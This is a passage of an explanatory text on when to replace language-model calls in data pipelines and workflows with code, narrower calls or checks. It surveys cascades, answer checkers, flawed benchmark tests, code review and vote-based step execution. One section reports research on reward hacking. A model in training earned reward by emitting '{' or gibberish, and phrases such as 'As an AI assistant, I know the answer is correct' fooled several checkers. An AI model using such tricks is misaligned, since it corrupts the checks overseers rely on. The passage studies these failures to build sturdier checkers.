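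Some data systems let the user set how much error is acceptable, then use a cheaper method as often as that limit allows. *Semantic Operators* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, LOTUS, which can answer a question written in ordinary language for every row of a table. LOTUS uses a small model for the clear cases instead of running a large model on every row.

For a yes-or-no filter, the user sets three numbers. The precision target is the share of accepted rows that the large model would also accept. The recall target is the share of all the rows the large model would accept that the filter must find. The failure probability is the chance of missing a target that the user is willing to run. LOTUS then works as follows:

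1. The small model gives every row a score for how strongly it favours "true" over "false".
2. LOTUS draws a sample, weighted towards high scores, and asks the large model to judge those rows.
3. From the sample, it sets an upper cut-off that should meet the precision target and a lower one that should meet the recall target. It allots half of the failure probability to each.
4. It accepts rows above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the large model.

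The election-data pipeline has the same structure, with fixed cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.95. LOTUS chooses its cut-offs separately for each question, with a safety margin that depends on sample size. Suppose a simplified version has a precision target of 90% and a failure probability of 20%, and the large model agrees with 96 of 100 sampled rows above a possible cut-off. The margin is about 2.5 points, which leaves 93.5%, so the cut-off passes. With 92 agreements, the margin is about 3.5 points, which leaves 88.5%, so LOTUS would need a stricter cut-off.

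Patel and colleagues used those settings, with a recall target of 90% as well, to check 1,000 factual claims. LOTUS got 91.0% right, compared with 91.2% when the large model judged every claim, and ran 1.7 times faster. A failure probability of 20% is generous, since it allows one query in five to miss a target, but LOTUS missed less often than that in 50 repeated trials.

The safety margin relies on the normal approximation, which can fail on small samples. If the large model agrees with all 50 sampled rows, the sample has no variation, so the simplified method calculates a margin of zero and puts the error rate at zero. But 50 rows without an error can't rule out an error rate of 6%. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) tested SUPG, an earlier method that LOTUS builds on. With a stated failure probability of 10%, SUPG missed its target more than 75% of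 the time in some cases.

An alternative method, BARGAIN, starts with the rows the small model is most confident about and works downwards, taking as many samples as it needs at each confidence level. It treats each sample as a bet that the small model's accuracy is above the target accuracy. The stake grows when the two models agree and shrinks when they don't. For a failure probability of 5%, BARGAIN accepts a level once the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 5% if the small model's accuracy is no better than the target.

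For a target of 90%, the largest possible bet grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with each agreement, so it needs 29 agreements in a row to pass the test. The table of clean runs gives the same number for a 10% tolerance. In practice, bets have to be smaller, because the largest one loses everything at the first disagreement. This test remains valid however often the system checks the results, unlike a simple count of clean runs.

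*Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two systems on ten collections of documents, with LOTUS adapted to a target for overall accuracy. The target was 95% agreement with the large model, with an allowed failure probability of 5%. LOTUS met it in 982 of 1,000 runs, but in only 87 of 100 on a collection of 489 long legal documents, possibly because the sample there was only about 49 documents. BARGAIN met the target in 988 runs and in at least 97 of 100 on every collection, but it avoided only 49% of the calls to the large model on average, compared with 83% for LOTUS.

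Gathering the evidence also costs money. A third system in the comparison, Task Cascade, has a model design a series of easier questions for each filter. It cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as asking the large model about every document.

A small model's reported confidence, even at 95%, is not a reliable substitute for the sampling. Hou and colleagues found that small models tend to overstate their confidence by amounts that differ between tasks, so a cut-off that works for one question may not work for another.

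Like the held-out test in code distillation, these guarantees cover agreement with a model, not correctness. To get a guarantee about correctness, a developer would need people to label the sample, which is slower but uses the same statistics.

The choice of target also matters. If 4% of expense claims are fraudulent, a filter that approves everything is 96% accurate and meets a 95% accuracy target. A recall target for fraud would rule that filter out, but Zeighami and colleagues prove that when a collection contains few true cases, no method can guarantee high recall without also flagging many false ones.

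A guarantee also covers only the collection the sample came from. New documents can differ from the old ones, just as the firmware's new output differed from what the parser expected. Hou and colleagues suggest watching the small model's scores, which the system computes for every document anyway, and resetting the cut-offs when the pattern of scores changes. Code that abstains on unfamiliar inputs can provide a similar warning, since a sudden rise in abstentions usually means the inputs have changed.

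## How easily can the step be checked, by a program or by a person?

A count of clean runs is only as reliable as the check that marks each run as clean. For some hard steps, that check is easy to write. A few lines of code can confirm that a seven-city itinerary satisfies every constraint, whatever produced it. A step like this can stay a model call, because code can reject a bad answer and call the model again, as the game-playing programs did with illegal moves.

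Code can't confirm that a dinner had a business purpose, and a person who sees only the label "business" has to judge the claim again from the start. A step like this gains most from being easier to inspect, so the call could return the label along with the words in the claimant's note that it relied on. *AI Evals*, a guide based on questions from a course on testing AI products, suggests something similar for an agent that writes medical reports. The doctor would see the facts extracted from the patient's history, each linked to its source, and could correct them before the agent writes the report. Comparing one fact with its source is quick, whereas checking a finished report may mean rereading the whole history.

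### Correct form, missing content

Automatic checks differ in how much they establish. A developer could test the number of diners that a model call reads from a receipt in several ways:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The value is a whole number | "three or four" | Any wrong whole number |
| The value is between 1 and 50 | 0 or 300 | 4 instead of 3 |
| It matches the number of main courses on the receipt | Many miscounts | Shared dishes, or a guest who ate only a starter |
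| A person compares it with the photograph | Most miscounts | Whatever that person overlooks |

Reading four diners instead of three is the error that lets an expensive dinner through, and the two cheapest checks can't catch it.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype built to summarise shift logs, the records that operators keep of events at an industrial site. In the first version, a single model call read the whole log and wrote the whole summary in JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read. All the outputs were valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. The model had silently dropped events and pending tasks, so the next crew could have mistaken a busy shift for a quiet one.

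The team listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and asked whether its value already existed in the log. This took hours rather than days, and more than half the fields turned out to be copies. The team then rebuilt the program in four passes:

1. Code copies the timestamps, entry numbers, severity levels and operators' descriptions, and puts the events in order.
2. A model call answers specific questions about each entry, such as which section it belongs in and what type of event it was.
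3. Code builds each record from the log and adds only the fields that the model had to supply. If the model has also returned a severity that differs from the log, the code keeps the log's value and records the discrepancy.
4. A second model call links the summary's conclusions to the entries that support them.

The new program produced complete summaries for seven of 15 test logs (47%). All the failures came from shifts in which the operator had recorded no system conditions, so the code had nothing to put in some sections. The team changed the program to write an entry listing what it had examined and reporting that it had found nothing. Completeness rose to 73% and then to 100%.

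That 100% still mostly reflects the summaries' form, because code now puts something in every required section and a summary passes the check almost regardless of what the model does. This also explains why the figure stayed at 100% when the team switched models. Microsoft tested that the copied fields match the log but gives no accuracy figures for the model's judgements, and it describes the links to supporting entries as the least validated part. The team used the same 15 synthetic logs to find the faults and to measure the repairs.

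Microsoft also doesn't report trying the simpler fix of running the completeness check on the original output and asking the model again for whatever was missing. Moving the copied fields into code would still have been sensible, because having a model copy a timestamp can introduce errors and has no benefit.

A summary could look complete but leave something out, because the printed code for the third pass loops over only the entries that the model assigned to each section. If the model omits one of five entries, the section still has four and passes the check. The entry is still in the raw log, but the next crew might not read that. Code could catch the omission by comparing the entry numbers that went in with those that came out. Microsoft may do this elsewhere in the program. An invented entry number is less dangerous, because the printed code would look it up, fail to find it and stop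 with an error.

### Rules that reject right answers

Checking is also a step, so the developer has to decide whether code or a model should do it. Researchers who train models on mathematics problems face this choice on a large scale. The model attempts a problem, a checker compares its final answer with the known one, and the training process rewards a match.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (earlier titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*), Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such checkers are wrong. They took 1,000 problems from each of four collections and had models write two answers to each problem, 8,000 in total. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong. Two people separately labelled a sample of 1,000 answers, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

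In tests of three widely used rule-based checkers, the answers they accepted were right more than 99% of the time. But on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers, and on the hardest collection only 78%. Rules tend to miss answers that are equivalent but look different, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90° for an angle. On a separate collection of science questions, the checkers accepted less than 60% of the right answers.

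The rules also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models can solve, because the answers to those problems are more complicated to compare. A team that upgrades its model but keeps the same checker could therefore measure less improvement than the model made.

A model can recognise many of these equivalent answers. Huang and colleagues ran the rules first and used a model to check only the answers that the rules rejected. This raised the share of right answers accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still right. A model trained with this combined checker averaged 57.3% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong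 model checker makes more difference when answers are harder to verify.

### Models that accept wrong ones

Huang and colleagues next trained a small model further as a checker. It improved on the fixed set of answers but failed badly when used to reward another model in training. After about 450 rounds, the model being trained began earning rewards by answering with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Its rewards rose sharply while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, collapsed.

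They then tried 13 such tricks on a range of checkers, using 471 problems. The table shows how often two of the tricks got a wrong answer accepted. The opening phrase was a line such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct".

| Checker | Opening phrase | Empty symbols such as "{" |
|---|---|---|
| Small general model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | 21.7% | 23.6% |
| The same model after training as a checker | 35.0% | 29.5% |
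| Mathematics model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 30.2% | 29.7% |
| Large general model (Qwen2.5-72B) | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Small checker that gives only a verdict (xVerify-3B) | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The last checker in the table returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues think this protects it, because there is no written reasoning for a misleading phrase to influence. In a further training run, the model being trained did not learn to exploit this checker. The large general model also did well, so today's leading models would presumably resist these particular tricks. Size wasn't a complete defence, though, since an average of 12% of the tricks still worked on a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

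Most developers never train a model against their checker, so nothing in their program is learning to cheat. But a milder version of the same pressure arises whenever a program retries until the checker approves, or a developer keeps rewording a prompt until its score improves. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability r and wrong ones with probability a. If attempts are independent and the program takes the first answer that the checker accepts, then:

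```
share of accepted answers that are wrong
    = (1 - p) × a / (p × r + (1 - p) × a)
```

If a checker accepts 86% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right 90% of the time, only 0.6% of accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right 30% of the time, 12% of accepted answers are wrong. So leaving a hard step to a model and checking the result works only if the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. Rules like those Huang and colleagues tested suit this well, since nearly everything they accept is right.

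Rejecting right answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the program just makes another call. But if the model always writes its answer in a form the rules don't recognise, every retry fails the same way, so the program needs a limit on attempts and a fallback.

### Tests that fit only one solution

Software tests are among the most trusted checkers, but they can contain the same fault. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, which come from the change that human programmers made at the time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

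- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for a diagram tool to show type information. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered more than the task asked for. One description contained a single bug, but the tests also checked the repairs of two others.
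- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages apply only to tasks that a model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole set. Sampling often-failed tasks also made the audit good at finding tests that reject correct solutions but poor at finding tests that accept wrong ones, because the sample would rarely have included a task whose tests were too easy.

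OpenAI had already tried to prevent this in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to produce the 500. It then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. This time the reviewers also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. That was the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the tasks, while an automated review with AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

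OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has some interest in blaming the tests, but a test that requires an unmentioned function name is plainly unfair. Overly strict tests also matter outside benchmarks, because developers often test a new version of a step against recorded outputs of the old one. If the test compares text, a function that returns "189" fails if the old model call wrote "189.00". The developer might then decide that code can't do the step.

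### Code, a model or a person as the checker

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares three kinds of checker, which it calls graders: code, models and human experts. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject valid answers that differ from the expected one. A model can handle nuance and free text, but it costs more, its results vary between runs, and its grades need to be checked against human judgements. Experts are the most trustworthy but the slowest. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, a model where necessary, and people sparingly, to check the other two.

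Rigid grading can reject correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce scientific results. A researcher found that the grading rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were random and so couldn't be reproduced exactly. After repairs, the score was 95%. Part of the increase came from running the model in a less restrictive program, so rigid grading doesn't account for all 53 points.

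Anthropic advises checking what an agent produced instead of the exact steps it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't foresee. For a flight booking, that means looking for the reservation in the airline's database, since the agent's message that it booked the flight is weak evidence. Code can therefore easily check some steps that seem to need a model to check them. In an example from *AI Evals*, a test can ask an assistant that manages contacts to create one, then query the database for exactly one matching record.

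If the check needs judgement, *AI Evals* recommends a separate model judge for each kind of failure that outputs only pass or fail. It also recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples by hand for each kind of failure and keeping 40% to 45% of them for a final test. Anthropic says a judge should also be able to answer "Unknown".

The final test should measure both the share of bad outputs that the judge catches and the share of good outputs that it passes. When failures are rare, a judge can have high overall accuracy even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 expense decisions are wrong, and a judge catches 80% of the wrong ones and passes 95% of the good ones. It flags 80 real errors and 495 correct decisions, so only about one flag in seven is real. Reviewers may soon stop reading the flags closely.

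The recommended sample is also too small to measure such a judge precisely. If a judge catches 40 of 50 bad outputs in the test, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so the test can identify a poor judge but not the better of two good ones.

### A medical authorisation, from specification to code

A person can inspect a program as well as its outputs. XY-Corp prints both the specification and the code for a workflow that handles prior authorisation for a GLP-1 agonist, a type of drug for diabetes and weight loss. Prior authorisation is the approval that an American insurer may require before it pays for a treatment.

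A narrower model call reads the patient's chart and returns four values: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, the latest A1C (a measure of average blood sugar over several months), the body mass index or BMI, and whether step therapy has failed, meaning that the patient has already tried the required earlier treatments without success. Code then makes the decision:

- It approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes.
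- Otherwise it approves the drug if the BMI is at least 30 and step therapy has failed.
- It denies everyone else.

Anyone can read this coverage rule, and the code matches the specification on it exactly.

The specification and the printed code differ on the check that comes before the rule. Under the specification, the program should confirm that the BMI is between 10 and 100. The printed code omits this check and instead sends the case to a person if the A1C is not between 3 and 20, which isn't in the specification.

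The difference matters because the decision depends on the BMI, not the A1C. Suppose a patient without diabetes has a BMI of 28.5 and has tried the earlier treatments, but the model drops the decimal point and returns 285. The specified check would stop this case, but the printed code approves it. If a BMI of 31.2 became 3.12, the code would deny a patient who qualifies. The code also unnecessarily sends a patient with a clear diabetes diagnosis to human review if the A1C is implausible.

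Close reading turns up smaller problems too:

- The A1C check first tests whether there is a value at all. Python treats zero as "no value" in such a test, so an impossible A1C of 0 passes without review.
- The field for step therapy can only be true or false. If the chart doesn't mention earlier treatments, the model has to choose one, and "false" can lead to a denial.
- The last step logs the decision and the version of the rules but not the four extracted values. The workflow engine may store them elsewhere. If it doesn't, an auditor couldn't see which BMI led to a denial.

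The mismatch may not be the model's mistake, because someone may have shortened the code for publication. Either way, XY-Corp's automatic checks would probably have missed it. The code has valid types and runs, and comparing its outputs with known answers would reveal the fault only if the test cases included an impossible BMI. The paper's writers apparently missed it too, even though the specification and the code are printed one after the other.

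Someone who read only the code would probably miss the fault, because a range check on A1C looks sensible. They would have to compare the code with the specification to see it. Neither the code nor the specification can show whether the model read the chart correctly. If the model wrongly reports a diabetes diagnosis, the code approves the drug and no range check applies. XY-Corp acknowledges that checking the form of the extracted values can't detect a false one.

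The model call could return the chart sentence that supports each value, and code could confirm that the sentence appears in the chart. This would catch invented evidence but not misread evidence. For example, if the model recorded diabetes for a patient based on a sentence about the patient's mother, the check would pass. But a reviewer could spot that mistake in seconds by reading the sentence, without opening the chart.

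### Readable rules and readable programs

The authorisation code is short enough to read in a minute. Cyclomatic complexity, the usual measure, is the number of decision points in a program plus one. The code scores between four and six, depending on whether a condition with "and" in it counts once or twice. XY-Corp's generated programs average 23.8, compared with the 8 it gives for human code.

The comparison is rough, because XY-Corp doesn't report measuring human programs for the same tasks. XY-Corp attributes the high score to long lists of alternative cases. These are tedious to read but easier to follow than nested conditions, and the measure treats both alike. The printed example is still far simpler than the typical program a reviewer would face. The learned workflows that bypassed their intended steps, some of them hundreds of steps long, would be even harder to check.

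One way to keep generated code readable is to ask for many small rules instead of one program. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, 2026) did this for venture capital, where investors try to predict which founders will succeed. They gave GPT-5.2 the profiles of 120 founders and had it write 30 rules, each a single Python expression that returns true or false. One rule returns true if the founder attended a top-50 university and has sold a company or taken one public.

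Code then applied every rule to 4,500 founders, of whom 9% had succeeded. Mahesh and colleagues kept a rule if it matched between 1% and 50% of all founders and those founders did significantly better than average. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, gave each remaining rule a weight. The researchers then showed GPT-5.2 where the rules had failed and asked it for 30 more rules.

Of the founders the final version picked, 37.5% had succeeded, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o judging each profile directly. But GPT-4o scored slightly higher, 25.7% to 25.0%, on a combined measure that also counts the successes each method missed. The reported figures are not quite consistent, because the precision and recall given for the rules imply a combined score of about 30%, not 25.0%. Mahesh and colleagues also selected the rules using the same founders they tested them on, which probably inflates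 the result.

The rules are easy to inspect. An investor can see that a rule favours graduates of famous universities and object to it, which would be difficult if a model gave only a verdict. Outsiders can also check the published list. Its most impressive rule concerns founders with security experience, who succeeded 6.5 times as often as average. But it matches only 0.38% of founders, about 17 people, which is below the paper's own minimum of 1%. It is unclear whether the final version used this rule.

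Understanding a decision takes more than reading a single rule, though. In the two rounds, 40 rules passed the test of statistical significance, so a founder's score could depend on dozens of weights. Even one rule can depend on code elsewhere. The rule about universities calls a helper function to turn a ranking into a number. If that function returned zero for a missing ranking, every unranked university would count as one of the top 50. Mahesh and colleagues didn't test whether investors could find a bad rule or predict what the rules would decide, although they call their method fully interpretable.

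### What reviewers notice

Experiments with programmers suggest that a reader may miss problems. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) analyzes results from 35 people who were asked to find small changes that researchers had made to code.

| Code under review | Changes found | Time per change |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Produced by the participant with a language model | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
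| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

A person reviewing code from an automatic compilation system is most like the last group, which missed a third of the changes despite knowing there were some to find. Participants could sometimes recognise a change in their own code because they remembered the original, so part of the gap reflects memory rather than understanding. A reviewer of newly generated code has no original to remember, though a written specification can partly take its place.

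The missing BMI check is an assertion, a line that states what must be true at a given point in a program, such as that BMI is between 10 and 100. Programmers seem to judge assertions especially badly. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether generated assertions were correct and complete. The programmers did poorly and were too sure of their answers. Explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit, so having a model annotate its code is unlikely to make up for a hurried review.

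Reviewers' expectations also affect what they look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 participants (37.5%) changed their criteria when the code was labelled as written by a model. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and more quality or consistency problems, while those who trusted it less expected more logic errors. A check on the wrong variable is a logic error in otherwise tidy code, so reviewers who trust AI more may be the most likely to miss it.

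Workshop participants in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) mentioned broken code most often as a difficulty in reviewing generated changes, followed by code that doesn't do what its author intended. The study concludes that both problems are better handled while the model is generating the code than during review. That makes sense for broken code, which a machine can detect by running it. But the A1C check ran without trouble, and only comparing it with the specification could show that it was the wrong check.

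A person can compare the program with its specification by running tests instead of reading the code. Someone who has seen only the specification can write a test case for each requirement, including cases with values that should never occur. Submitting a chart with a BMI of 285 would have exposed the missing check, whether the program had four branches or twenty-four.

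## When is a narrower model call the better replacement?

In XY-Corp's authorisation workflow, code applies the insurer's rule, but a model has to read the patient's chart. Many workflows have a step like this, where nobody can write a rule that works on the raw input. The developer can still narrow the call by showing the model less material, asking it fewer questions, allowing fewer answers or using a smaller model.

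| What becomes narrower | What improves | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Fewer tokens to pay for; stray cues can't affect the answer; a reviewer has less to read | A detail that the step turns out to need |
| Question | One output to test, and one place to look when it is wrong | Connections between one judgement and another |
| Permitted outputs | Code can use the answer without interpreting prose | Any answer the developer didn't list, such as "unclear" |
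| Size of the model | Lower cost, and usually a faster reply | Accuracy on harder cases, and sometimes the ability to abstain |

In the expense claim, the call that judges the business purpose receives only the note and the list of attendees. If the receipt shows two children's menus, the dinner was probably a family outing, but this call has no access to the receipt.

Context can account for most of a system's cost. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system that makes five kinds of model call. One kind turns a request such as "turn off the tv" into commands for particular devices. Its prompt lists every device in the building and averages 28,122 tokens. When a hosted model (one that a provider runs and charges for by use) makes all the calls, this kind accounts for 81% of the bill. Code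 could shorten the prompt by first selecting the devices in the room the user named. But if it left out the right device, the model could not choose it, just as Elicit's answering step could not use a paragraph the selecting step dropped.

Restricting the outputs doesn't stop the model from choosing a valid but wrong one. Kasnesis and colleagues' tests included requests for devices that the building didn't have, where the right answer was to do nothing. The models issued 70 commands in response, and 53 of those named a real device in the building other than the one the user meant. Limiting the model to valid device names would not have blocked any of those 53. It would also have turned the other 17 into commands for real devices, unless the model could still return an empty list.

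### Narrow calls on 19 tasks

On XY-Corp's invoices, fixed code with narrow extraction calls matched or beat a single direct call. Kumar and colleagues ran a broader comparison, using DeepSeek-V3.1 on 19 tasks that ranged from working out dates to handling a shop's customer service. For each task, they built a fixed workflow by hand and compared it with an agent loop that had the same tools and pseudo-tools, and with a single call that used the framework's default prompt. They also tried single calls with hand-tuned prompts.

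| Arrangement | Average score | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 0.64 | $0.70 |
| Agent loop | 0.56 | $1.66 |
| Single call, default prompt | 0.47 | $0.44 |
| Single call, tuned prompt | 0.50 | $0.46 |
| Single call, tuned prompt with thinking | 0.56 | $0.46 |

The agent loop cost more than twice as much as the workflow and scored lower, partly because its tool calls often failed due to syntactic or semantic errors. The best single call matched the loop's score for less than a third of the cost. Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the single call's score to instructions that suggest a procedure. These instructions describe the steps of a workflow, but the model carries them all out in one call.

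The workflows got much of their lead from the seven tasks, out of 19, where they had deterministic tools for jobs such as working out baggage fees or querying patient records. On those tasks, the workflows averaged 0.70 and the tuned prompts with thinking averaged 0.45. Among the tasks that needed only calculation, the gap was largest for baggage fees, where a model read the request and code applied the airline's rules. That workflow scored 0.98 and the tuned prompt scored 0.46.

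In the other 12 workflows, every named step was a narrower model call. For these, the tuned prompts averaged 0.62 and the workflows 0.60, effectively a tie, and the prompts cost about 60% as much. So the comparison is good evidence for moving calculations and lookups out of the model, but much weaker evidence that splitting the remaining reasoning into separate calls makes it more accurate.

Splitting did help on some of the 12 tasks. The workflow scored 0.68 to the tuned prompt's 0.46 at identifying a murderer from a story, and 0.58 to 0.37 at tracking objects as people moved them. A restricted context should help most with stories like these, which are long and full of details that each matter to only one part of the reasoning.

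The scores don't measure the value of a workflow's trace. If a single call is as accurate and cheaper, the developer has to decide whether the trace is worth the extra cost, which averages 17 cents per 100 cases for the 12 tasks.

The workflows probably varied in quality, because the paper's coauthors, most of them current or future master's students, each built one to three over about six weeks. A stronger model might also change the ranking.

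### When one call did better

The single call beat the workflow on three tasks even with its default, untuned prompt. The widest gap was on questions about a small table of penguins, where the single call answered about 56 of 60 correctly and the workflow about 38 (0.93 against 0.63). The single call also did better at identifying geometric shapes (0.53 against 0.30) and checking basketball teams' plans (0.67 against 0.61). With tuning and thinking, it won on nine tasks.

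Kumar and colleagues don't report which step of the penguin workflow failed. The table and the question fit into one short prompt, so there was little distraction to remove, and each of the four pseudo-tools added a chance of dropping or garbling a value.

The problem may be that particular split. When Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly rewrote the penguin workflow, the best version scored 92% on a small evaluation set, up from 54%, and the best workflow for geometric shapes scored 86%, up from 50%. But even after rewriting, the penguin workflow only matched the score that a single untuned call had achieved on the test set.

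A result on medical scores suggests that some tasks are better divided by type of problem than by stage of work. The hand-made tools followed the stages: choose the right calculator, extract the patient's values, compute the answer. Each induced tool instead handled one type of calculation from start to finish. In an agent loop, the induced tools raised accuracy from 58.2% to 66.4% and cut input tokens by 60%. Kumar and colleagues picked this toolkit as the best of 12 variants, so luck may account for part of the gain. But dividing the work by calculation makes sense, because it is hard to extract the right values from a patient's record without knowing which formula will use them.

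The same problem would arise if a developer used one call to extract the amount from a receipt and another to extract the currency. Some Swiss receipts print the total in both francs and euros. One call could return 180 from the franc line and the other could return "euros". The combined result, 180 euros, would be wrong even though both values appear on the receipt.

Asking a model to split up its own work doesn't reliably help. In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) added a prompt for structured decomposition to a set of tool-using tasks, and every model they tested it on scored lower. The simplest check for over-splitting is to merge two neighbouring steps and run the same cases again. If accuracy holds or rises, keeping the steps separate only added cost, unless someone needs to inspect the value passed between them.

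### A million moves, one call at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the task of solving the Tower of Hanoi as far as possible. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

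Their system, MAKER, uses separate model calls for each move:

1. The program gives the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards the reply if it is in the wrong format or reaches the limit of 750 tokens.
4. The program repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

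With gpt-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, MAKER completed the puzzle without a single wrong move.

The voting rule explains how this is possible. Let p be the chance that one reply is right, k the required lead and s the number of moves. In the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with each other. If errors are independent, then:

```
P(all s moves are right) = (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)^(-s)
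```

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is wrong. If the program requires a lead of one vote, it accepts the first reply, and the chance of a perfect run is practically zero. A lead of two raises that chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle needs only slightly more votes per move.

The expected cost is approximately:

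```
cost = c × s × k / (v × (2p - 1))
```

Here c is the price of one reply and v is the share of replies that the program doesn't discard. When nearly all replies are valid and correct, each move takes about three calls, so the 20-disk puzzle took more than three million. A developer can also use the formula to choose a model by measuring p on a sample of moves. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

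Discarding bad replies mattered because errors were not fully independent. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and some moves had far more errors than others. When the program repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were wrong on more moves. One move needed 18 rounds of voting.

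### The same puzzle in seven lines

A short recursive function, one that calls itself on a smaller version of the problem, produces the same solution:

```python
def move(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print(n, source, target)
        move(n - 1, spare, target, source)

move(20, 0, 2, 1)
```

To move 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the function moves the top 19 out of the way, moves the largest, then puts the 19 back on top. It moves the 19 in the same way, and so on down to a single disk. An ordinary laptop can run it in seconds without a model call, and if it works for one number of disks, it works for every larger number.

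Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a very long series of steps, so they supplied the strategy in every prompt, and the model only had to follow it. For a developer who only needs the moves, each step is a clear candidate for code because the rule is already in the prompt.

The voting method is more useful for steps that have no such rule, but it depends on conditions that the puzzle meets unusually well. The position of the disks contains everything the next call needs, so splitting the task loses no information. The program can count votes because it can check whether two replies match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues also require that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one, because voting can't correct a consistent mistake.

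The researchers have started on tasks where nobody supplies the steps. Models propose ways to split a problem, then vote on the proposals. The first test was multiplying large numbers, which code also does better.

### The case for small models

gpt-4.1-mini was good enough because each call had so little to do. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, make this into a general argument. They work at NVIDIA, and by a small model they mean one that runs at a practical speed on a consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly fewer than ten billion parameters. They argue that most calls in agent systems are repetitive and narrow, so a small model can handle them, and that serving a model with seven billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

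They estimate how many calls small specialised models could take over in three open-source systems:

- 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates the roles in a software company
- 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows
- 70% in Cradle, which operates desktop programs from screenshots.

These are judgements about the kinds of work each system does. Belcak and colleagues didn't report running a small model in any of the three.

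They also answer several objections, including that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, however narrow the task. They reply that a developer can train the small model further on the task, and that a well-designed system breaks problems into steps too simple for the difference to matter. The penguin workflow shows the risk of relying on the second part of that reply.

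Another objection is that a small model may cost more to run than a large one. A provider with many customers can keep its machines busy, while a company's own small model may sit idle and still need someone to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept this objection as valid but say the answer depends on the case. A company with 100 expense claims a day would probably pay more to run its own model than to rent a large one for a few seconds at a time. They also concede that large models have an advantage because the industry has already invested heavily in serving them.

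For the further training, they suggest 10,000 to 100,000 recorded examples, so the same company would need at least 100 days to collect enough from one step.

NVIDIA promised to publish all correspondence about the paper, but its page of responses shows only one letter and mentions a backlog. The writer, Alexei Novikov, broadly agrees with the paper and points out that some people now present reasoning models as an alternative to workflows altogether. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument, and its developer site follows a summary of the paper with a list of NVIDIA products for building such systems. The same page allows for large models where their general abilities are indispensable.

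### Measuring each call separately

Kasnesis and colleagues tested the argument by running nine models on 280 cases from Wactorz's five kinds of call. The best all-round model they could run on their own machine was Google's Gemma4 26B.

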